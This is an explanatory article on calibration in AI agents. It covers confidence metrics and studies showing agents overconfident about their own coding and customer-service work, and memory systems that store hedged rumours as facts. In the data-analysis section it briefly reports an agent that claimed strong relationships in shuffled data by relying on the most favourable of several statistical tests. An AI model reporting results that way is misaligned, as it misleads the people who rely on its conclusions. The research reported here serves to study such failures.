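# Calibrating an AI agent's confidence in its memories, inferences and tool results, and why coherence is not reliability

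## What does it mean for an agent's confidence to be calibrated?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and keeping records as it goes. Its confidence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim being true, and its confidence in a task is the probability it assigns to completing it. An agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right. For example, 80% of the claims to which a calibrated agent assigns 80% confidence are true.

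Weather forecasters have worked with calibration since at least 1950, but their job ends with stating a probability, while an agent goes on to act. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), whoever controls the agent must decide at each step whether to trust its next action, have it abstain, or hand the task to a person. If the agent is right only 50% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, that person or system can make the wrong decision, such as letting the agent make a purchase nobody wanted.

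### A flight booking and its four sources

Suppose a user writes to a travel-booking assistant, "Get me to Lisbon for Thursday's workshop, nothing too expensive." The assistant buys a €140 seat on the 7:15 flight on Thursday morning. It bases the purchase on four claims. Its memory contains a note that the user prefers morning flights. It infers that landing before noon is early enough, because a calendar entry puts the workshop at 2 p.m. It reads "nothing too expensive" as a request for the cheapest fare. The airline's database returned an available seat at €140.

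Any of these can be wrong while the other three are right. The note may be based on a single trip in March, when the evening flight was full. The user may have promised to help set up the room at ten. By "nothing too expensive", the user may have meant "no business class", and would gladly pay more for a ticket they could change. The database may have returned an old copy of the fare. The remedies also differ. The assistant can repeat the query to check the fare, but it has to ask the user what they meant.

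Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, build a formal account around a very similar flight-booking agent. The agent can read its full record of the conversation, but it sees the booking database only through tool calls. Messages from the user and the tools come from outside, and the agent cannot directly compute how uncertain they are. Oh and colleagues used the agent's own language model to estimate how predictable a simulated user's messages were, and got values that differed markedly from those of the model that had produced the messages. They also write the uncertainty of a whole trajectory (the sequence of the agent's actions and observations) as a sum over its steps.

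We also have to choose what a confidence refers to. Hathidara argues that, for controlling an agent, the confidence at each step should be the probability that the whole task succeeds given everything so far, because many next steps may be acceptable and "was this step correct?" often has no definite answer. For a stored note or a database result, the natural target is narrower, namely the probability that the claim is true now.

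### Scoring a set of confidences

Take $N$ tasks. Let $c_i$ be the confidence the agent gave to task $i$, and $y_i$ the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration is perfect if, for every value $c$ that the agent uses, a share $c$ of the tasks with that value succeed. Few tasks share exactly the same number, so evaluators sort them into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

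$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$, $\bar y_b$ the share of them that succeeded and $\bar c_b$ their mean confidence. The result always belongs to a particular set of tasks. An assistant with a low ECE on direct flights may have a high one on journeys with three connections.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successful tasks from failed ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful task had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half.

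$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_{1}n_{0}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the successes and failures. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts only strict wins, with no half point for ties, so an agent that gave every task the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5.

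The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Now let the booking assistant attempt ten tasks, of which five succeed. The table compares three ways in which it might have rated them.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to all ten | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
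| 50% to all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% to the five that succeed, 70% to the five that fail | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 |

If the agent rates every booking at 80%, the gap is $0.80-0.50=0.30$, and the Brier score is half of $0.2^2$ plus half of $0.8^2$, or 0.34. Rating every booking at 50% removes the gap but hardly helps the user, who still can't tell which five bookings will fail. Rescaling a constant rating can't provide that information. The ratings of 90% and 70% have the worst ECE in the table but are easily the most useful, because anyone who noticed the pattern could hold back every booking rated 70%. Rescaling these ratings would fix their calibration.

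Real models show the same split. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that draw on several passages, then used different methods to assign confidence to the same answers, 63% of which were correct. The average probability of the answer's words gave an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, gave an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The model's own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37, the same results a model would get by stating complete certainty every time.

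The Brier score has a further property that makes it attractive as a target. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the agent reports $c$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2.$$

The agent's report affects only the last term, which vanishes when $c=p$. In the table, this term is $(0.8-0.5)^2=0.09$, which accounts for the drop from 0.34 to 0.25. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, so the Brier score is proper. The absolute difference $\lvert c-y\rvert$ is improper, although it looks just as reasonable. At $p=0.6$ its expected value is $0.6-0.2c$, and an agent minimizes this by claiming 100%. The choice of rule becomes important once developers use scores to train models.

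Differences in accuracy can distort comparisons between published calibration scores. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that if a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right at rate $a$, its ECE is $\lvert a-q\rvert$. If two assistants both say 80% about everything, but one succeeds on five tasks in ten and the other on seven, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10, even though they express the same confidence. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, the further one model was ahead in accuracy, the lower its raw ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67). When Yang and colleagues compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the ranking often reversed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent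 models, while discrimination had improved on only one benchmark. Their calibration score is one minus the raw ECE, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from models succeeding more often.

The other mistake is to pool all the steps when an agent reports confidence at each one. A single AUROC over all steps can be high because confidence reflects how easy the task is, how well the current attempt is going, or how close the attempt is to its end. Only the second counts as foresight about the attempt. Hathidara found that a predictor using only the step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in three simulated environments, equalling or beating the trained agent's stated confidence in two of them.

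### Where a confidence number comes from

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), gave early and fairly hopeful evidence that language models can provide a usable measure of confidence. Models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the answer options were shown with letter labels. The researchers showed models their own answers, asked whether each was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "True", now known as P(True). They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions remained partly informative on new kinds of question, but they were not well calibrated there. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked newer models to predict their success on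 coding tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't.

Researchers obtain such numbers in three main ways: from the probabilities of the model's words, from agreement among repeated answers, and by asking.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Averaging the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives a confidence score without running the model again. On multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer, the score reflects the model's confidence in that answer. In free text, it mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing, because probability is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The score also depends heavily on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim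 and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text before them. Replacing a bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer raised the mean token score from 0.15 to 0.73 and its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.70 throughout, so which signal looked better on average depended on the prompt.

Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence for agents. Agents usually reason before they answer, and Damani and colleagues observe that a model tends to settle on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer have probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer is correct. Oh and colleagues note that many of the strongest commercial models do not consistently expose token probabilities.

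The second approach is to put the same question to the model several times and see how often the answers agree. The share that agree is called self-consistency. Semantic entropy refines it by grouping answers according to meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. Sample $k$ answers. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, which a second language model can judge. Then compute the entropy over the clusters:

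$$H=-\sum_{m}p_m\log p_m$$

where $p_m$ is the share of answers in cluster $m$. The original version adds up token probabilities within each cluster instead of counting answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well, which makes the method usable on a model that returns only text. Dividing by $\log k$, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does, puts the result between 0 and 1.

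Suppose the booking assistant names a flight ten times, and seven answers mean the 7:15 while three mean the 11:40. The semantic entropy is then $H=0.61$, or 0.27 after division by $\log 10$. If all ten sentences were worded differently, the normalized entropy over exact strings would be 1, the maximum, and the assistant would look completely uncertain. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. Those models are now several generations old. Clustering can also go wrong. When asked when a television service had launched, one model sometimes gave a full date and sometimes only the year, and the method counted this as disagreement.

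In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters. They found that base models, which have only been trained to predict text, are well calibrated when confidence is measured by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and taking the share in the largest group. Roughly, their explanation is that if a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its samples agreed 70% of the time, it could reduce its prediction error by lowering the probability of the majority answer on those questions, and training usually finds improvements that easy. The argument requires that the model can tell, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Agents normally reason step by step, which breaks that condition, and have normally been trained further by reinforcement to follow instructions, which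 also breaks the calibration.

The more immediate obstacle is that running a hundred-step task ten times takes far more compute than sampling one sentence ten times. Some actions, such as buying a ticket, also can't be repeated just to check whether the results agree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the compute needed by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, but this requires access to that state.

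Asking the model to state a probability, in words or numbers, is the least resource-intensive option. This verbalized confidence works through any interface and adds a few tokens per step, but it depends on the model complying. In one of Hathidara's shopping experiments, the untrained 7-billion-parameter agent produced a properly formatted number in only 8% of samples. There is also no theory to explain why the number should be right, and Oh and colleagues argue that the growing record of a long task inflates it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stated confidence exceeded the observed success rate for all three prompting methods tested, and concludes that the numbers can rank cases but need recalibration before they are treated as probabilities.

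No confidence signal is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency, verbalized confidence and P(True) for one small commercial model on 50 hard science questions. Self-consistency tracked correctness most closely, but verbalized confidence was better for choosing which answers to discard. The sample is too small for any of these differences to be secure. In a pilot by Oh and colleagues on simulated customer-service tasks, token-based scores and verbalized confidence predicted success or failure with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

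### Calibration, reliability and coherence

Reliability is how often an agent's beliefs or results are correct when someone checks them against the world. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include consistent behaviour, robustness, predictability and safety.) An agent can be calibrated without being reliable, like the assistant that says 50% and fails half the time. If an agent claims 60% confidence but succeeds on 95 bookings in a hundred, it is reliable but badly calibrated.

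Coherence is how well a set of beliefs or outputs fit together. It can mean that repeated answers agree, that the notes in a memory store do not contradict one another, or that stated probabilities obey the rules of probability, which they often do not. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, their confidences added up to between roughly 198% and 315%. Since only one option can be right, calibrated confidences would average 25% per option, whereas a total of 198% means an average near 50%. This kind of incoherence reveals miscalibration even when the correct answers are unknown.

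Coherent confidence can still be unreliable. A model that puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three obeys the rules of probability. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help when a model's errors are systematic, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero.

Suppose the booking assistant's note about morning flights is wrong. The note leads the assistant to search only for departures before ten, so every flight the database returns fits the note. The cheapest lands before noon, which fits the inference about the workshop. Asked ten times, the assistant picks the 7:15 every time. The memory, inference, tool result and repeated samples now all agree, mostly because of one mistaken note. If another memory had contradicted the note, the assistant might have stopped to ask. The general question is whether, and under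 what conditions, agreement among an agent's beliefs is evidence that they are true.

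## How well do agents predict their own success?

An agent's estimate of its chance of success combines everything it believes about a task in one number, which researchers can compare with the outcome. Most such studies use coding tasks, because automated tests can show whether the code works.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents repair or extend real software projects. A solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. Each model attempted every task, and for each attempt a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. The second agent could read files and search the project's history, but it couldn't run or change any code.

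The researchers collected estimates at several points. Before the work, the estimating agent had only the task description and the project. After the work, it also had the patch (the proposed set of changes) and estimated how likely the patch was to be correct. In a variant of this review, the prompt told the agent to look for bugs before giving a number. The table shows the average estimates and how well they separated successes from failures.

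| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

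Every average is far above the true success rate. The errors are also lopsided. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. The Brier scores for the nine combinations of model and method range from 0.26 to 0.77. An agent that always answered "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than all nine.

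Discrimination, the ability to tell success from failure, is harder to judge because the sample is small. Gemini solved only 22 tasks. Claude's AUROC before the work was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.78, so even the best values in the table are compatible with almost no discrimination. All three models did slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant, and I give the pattern some weight only because it has a plausible mechanism.

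Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing a finished patch pays more attention to how reasonable it looks and less to how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was that the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine could not be looked up. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

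Self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, because in a smaller test on 25 tasks, models overestimated each other's patches as well as their own. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models therefore rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT did solve more of the full set of tasks.

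### Doubt in the middle of a task

If an agent's confidence fell when an attempt was going wrong, its operator could stop it early or call in a person. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude thus ended up below its true success rate of 27%.

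Confidence fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed. At each checkpoint, the two groups' average confidence differed by no more than about five points. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 only because its estimates moved down towards 35%, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Claude's confidence dropped by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 points in failed ones, so a sharp loss of confidence was, if anything, a weak sign of success. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but with 22 successes this could easily be chance.

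Barkan and colleagues had found confidence moving in the opposite direction. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 70 tool calls for each of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, and asked for a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC at first. Then their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they were failing, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly as they worked. The models with step-by-step reasoning did no better than the others, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

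The two studies used different models, tasks and wordings of the question. Kaddour and colleagues asked in their prompt about signs of confusion in the attempt, which may itself have produced doubt. Whatever the reason, a rising or falling estimate does not mean the same thing for every agent. Before using one as an alarm, a developer would need to check whether it moves differently in that agent's failed attempts than in its successful ones.

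### Asking for bugs

The prompt to look for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models in the main comparison. It reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Prompting an agent to look for bugs can help, as a case from the OpenLibrary project shows. A patch added an identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. The ordinary reviewing agent found this sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success, but the patch failed. The agent looking for bugs had followed the data further, reported that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and given the patch a 25% chance.

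When most patches fail and most estimates are high, anything that lowers all the estimates will improve calibration. A better ECE therefore doesn't prove that a new prompt often helps the agent tell sound patches from broken ones. Suppose an ordinary review gives 80% to a sound patch and 75% to a broken one. If the new prompt takes 12 points off both, they get 68% and 63%. Both numbers are closer to the true success rate, but the gap between them is still five points. If the prompt instead takes 8 points off the sound patch and 16 off the broken one, they get 72% and 59%, and the 13-point gap makes the broken patch easier to pick out.

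Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing how far estimates fell on successful and failed attempts. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, a nearly uniform shift. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so searching for bugs seems to have helped these two models detect real faults. This evidence is tentative because neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). Kaddour and colleagues do not establish why GPT behaved differently, but it may have found as many apparent faults in sound patches as in broken ones.

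For GPT, a simple rescaling of the ordinary estimates, fitted to known outcomes, was much better calibrated than the new prompt, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30. The low ECE makes the rescaled estimates look more useful than they are. With an AUROC of 0.58, a fitted curve would place most patches near 35%, which is little more help than the booking assistant's 50% for every flight.

Combining an agent's estimates from before and after the work also affected calibration and discrimination differently. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher gave GPT the best AUROC of any method, 0.68, but also the worst overconfidence.

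### Agreement between the three models

Asking several models may not catch these mistakes. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

That is much worse than a coin toss, and the table above helps to explain why. The models' average estimates ranged from 64% to 99%, so most of the agreements must have been shared predictions of success. If an agreement counts as correct only when all three models succeed, those predictions could be right on at most 22% of tasks, the share Gemini solved. The models agreed because they shared a bias towards optimism, so asking a second and third model added very little.

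When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Wrong agreements fell from about 76 tasks to about 27, and correct ones rose from about 11 to about 17. Some of this improvement probably comes from the lower estimates, since more of them would now fall below 50%, and predicting failure is more often correct on a benchmark where most attempts fail. Still, disagreement between the models was now at least a reason to look more closely at a patch.

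Running one model several times can mislead in a similar way. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) examined 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. Llama 4 submitted in 99% of runs and solved 18%. Gemini submitted least often, in 70% of runs, but solved 50%, more than GPT-5. In a typical bad case, the agent submitted a plausible patch in all five runs, and all five failed because they shared the same misreading of the bug. When Mehta gave the models code in which the bug had already been fixed, most of them edited it anyway.

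Submitting a patch is weaker evidence of overconfidence than stating a high probability, because an agent may submit work it doubts if failure carries no penalty. But the effect on the person receiving the patch is much the same.

### Customer service and data analysis

An agent's confidence is harder to interpret in customer service than in coding, because the agent often has to find out what the customer wants, whereas coding tasks come with a full description at the start. Oh and colleagues ran their pilot on τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. They tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, and averaged each confidence signal over the whole conversation.

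| | Tasks solved | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The signals had a statistically significant correlation with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. The last row provides almost no evidence, because Kimi failed only about four telecom tasks. In the two retail rows, neither signal would be much use for deciding which conversations to pass to a person.

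Oh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to averaging an agent's confidence over the whole conversation. Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item but hasn't said for what. One agent reasons its way to a guess and proceeds confidently. Another asks, and its messages look less certain. The second agent is more likely to succeed, but the average ranks it lower. A measure for tasks like this would have to give credit for questions that remove uncertainty.

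Data analysis often has no answer key, so *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could predict how repeatable a conclusion was. GPT-5.2-Codex answered yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). One question was whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent ran 100 analyses of each dataset with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns or a leading remark in the question. It ran another 100 after the researchers had shuffled every column, which destroyed any real relationship in the data.

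A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. It was poor at telling typical analyses from extreme ones. The rank correlation between its estimates and the percentage of other runs that were actually more positive was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, but the true percentages necessarily range from near 0 for the most positive runs to near 100 for the least positive.

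Repeated runs test whether a result is stable, not whether it is correct, but someone who runs an analysis once needs to know how stable the result is. All 11 datasets produced a "yes" in at least one run, but the repeated runs supported a "yes" for only five. On shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship because it had tried several statistical tests and relied on the one with the most favourable result.

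### What varies between models

Rabanser and colleagues made the widest comparison, with 15 models. After each model finished a task, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 while it could still see the full record of its work. They used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

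On τ-bench, every model was severely overconfident, though the newer Claude models were modestly better. Calibration was noticeably better on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 15 models that was consistently underconfident. Overconfidence is therefore the usual result across coding and customer service, but it is not a fixed property of language models. A developer who lowered every agent's estimates by a standard amount would make some of them worse, such as those of Opus 4.7 on GAIA.

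Discrimination depends even more on the task. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether accuracy rises when a user discards the answers with the lowest confidence. On GAIA it did for most models, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On τ-bench, discarding these answers was no better than discarding answers at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. Yet in recent models, discrimination has improved on τ-bench, while on GAIA it has stalled or, in some of the newest, got worse. The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level, and 26 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

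Errors in benchmarks cause some of the measured overconfidence, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration for almost all the models. Faulty tests could also inflate the gaps on coding benchmarks. But to explain the whole gap that Kaddour and colleagues found after agents had finished the work, the tests would have to reject correct patches on 34% to 55% of tasks.

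More capable models are not reliably better at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them, with reasoning switched off so that the models couldn't solve the task first. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to be better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, though several of their models made this distinction better than most Claude models.

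The same researchers also measured what overconfidence costs. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them and would break even on average if it accepted everything. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts. Its profits rose because it had become more cautious, but it got no better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept earning roughly nothing. Every model still predicted more than 50% success after repeated failures. The models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates, so the losses came mainly from the estimates.

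The agents in these studies may distinguish successes from failures partly by recognizing hard tasks. This helps users decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust the attempt the agent has just made. Hathidara tested separately how well a 7-billion-parameter agent could recognize hard tasks and judge individual attempts. Before training, the agent's stated confidence predicted success about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 in three simulated environments. After training, the agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

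The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from April and May 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, so the exact gaps may well have changed. Research from autumn 2026 points to one possible source of improvement, although it covers only small open models with between 6.7 and 14 billion parameters. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the models' internal states to predict whether agents working with Bash, SQL and Python would succeed. These predictions were consistently better than those based on the generated text and its probabilities. At least in these models, the internal state contains information about success that is missing from the usual confidence signals.

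## How do guesses come to be stored as facts in an agent's memory?

An agent often begins a task with notes from earlier tasks, and it usually can't check them against the conversations they came from. Most agents keep these notes in a memory system, software that selects statements worth keeping, rewrites them in fewer words and retrieves the relevant ones later. Any of these steps can make a guess look like a fact.

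Suppose a manager, Sam, tells an assistant on 3 March, "I think Dana may be moving to the Oslo team." The remark contains a claim and two hedges ("I think" and "may"), and the assistant also knows who said it and when. The table shows one way the assistant could lose everything except the claim.

| Step | What the assistant has afterwards | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | "3 March: Sam said Dana is moving to the Oslo team" | Both hedges |
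| Summarizing | "Dana moving to Oslo team" | Sam and the date |
| Merging with another note | "Dana, of the Oslo team, manages the Hansen account" | The fact that the move was still to come |
| Retrieval | The merged note, in answer to "Where does Dana work?" | Any sight of the original remark |
| Reuse | A staff list with Dana under Oslo, which the assistant also stores | The link between the list and Sam's remark |

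The memory now holds two records that agree, and both are based on something Sam wasn't sure of. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, on invented conversations.

### Writing the note

In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon, an independent researcher, tested how two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored a casual second-hand remark that someone called Alice had become an administrator. Kwon worded the remark in five ways, and both products turned all five into a plain statement of fact with a date. A third store, which saved each message word for word, kept the tentative wording every time. Changing the language model that wrote mem0's notes made little difference, because all four models tested dropped the hedge in at least four of the five versions.

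A memory system can drop the date from a statement even when the statement didn't start as a rumour. Kwon also wrote sessions in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role in a conversation that the memory system never saw. In all four sessions, both products kept the statement about her promotion with nothing to show that it might be out of date. Both products updated the record when someone corrected it within the same session.

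These tests show that hedges can disappear, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) had a model write notes from old business emails, then judged 94 of the notes by hand. Of the 29 that would mislead a later reader, only two had lost a hedge, the speaker's identity or a similar qualification. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, someone had emailed Lynn and Steve to ask whether logistics could build a report, and the model wrote, "Lynn works with Steve in logistics." In conversations that Kwon had constructed to contain hearsay, lost qualifications accounted for 11 of 20 misleading notes. Kwon was the only judge and gave the same label to just 70% of the notes in a repeat test, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that lost hedges matter mainly where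 people pass on rumours, as Sam did, whereas in business email the guess is more often the model's own.

A rewrite can also add detail that makes a rumour look checked. mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a note that dated her promotion to "around late July or early August 2026".

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of what memory systems store. The researchers used language models to write life histories for 20 imaginary users and turn them into about 30,000 rounds of dialogue. They listed nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should store or update. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct. Because the researchers inspected the memory after each session, they could tell whether an error arose when the system extracted a fact, updated it or used it to answer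 a question.

| | Facts extracted | Accuracy of stored notes | False assistant claims ignored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 53% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 81% | 5% | 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 45% | 62% | 67% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 52% | 16% | 54% |
| Zep | not available | not available | not available | 47% | 55% |

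The third column is the most relevant to stored guesses. Chen and colleagues had the assistant mention false but plausible details about the user, who neither confirmed nor denied them. MemOS ignored only 45% of these details and stored the rest. If the assistant remarks, "Since Dana is joining Oslo, I'll update the calendar," and Sam says nothing, a system like this may well store the move as an established fact. Memobase ignored the largest share of false details, but largely because it stored little of anything. When the researchers added irrelevant dialogue to extend each user's history to a million tokens, MemOS ignored only 29%.

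At the updating stage, the systems wrote a wrong new value in at most about 1% of updates but missed 37% to 94% of the changes. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the misses to extraction, because a system can't revise a fact that it never stored. At the final stage, 15% to 30% of answers were wrong or made up. GPT-4o helped create the data, wrote the answers and graded the results, so its biases may have influenced the scores. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system with the best results on most measures.

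### Making the notes shorter

Even if the first note keeps Sam's doubt, the memory system may later have to shorten the note, which could remove the doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested which expressions of doubt survive shortening. Kwon wrote two versions of each of 60 claims, with the same information about source and certainty in both. In Dana's case, one version would read "Dana is moving to the Oslo team (per Sam; unconfirmed)". The other would move the words in parentheses to separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY.

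A model then compressed eight notes at a time, seven of them filler, into 25 or 12 words in total. A separate model call, given only the compressed text, classified the claim as stated as fact, stated as doubtful or missing. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt remained in 30% of cases when it had labels and 14% when it was in brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Kwon then wrote 60 more claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The results were almost the same, at 29% and 13%.

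For Haiku at 25 words, 21% of the bracketed claims kept their doubt, 28% were stated as facts and 52% disappeared. Of the labelled claims, 44% kept their doubt, 11% were stated as facts and 45% disappeared. The main benefit of the labels here was to cut the share of claims stated as facts by more than half, since a claim that disappears can't mislead anyone.

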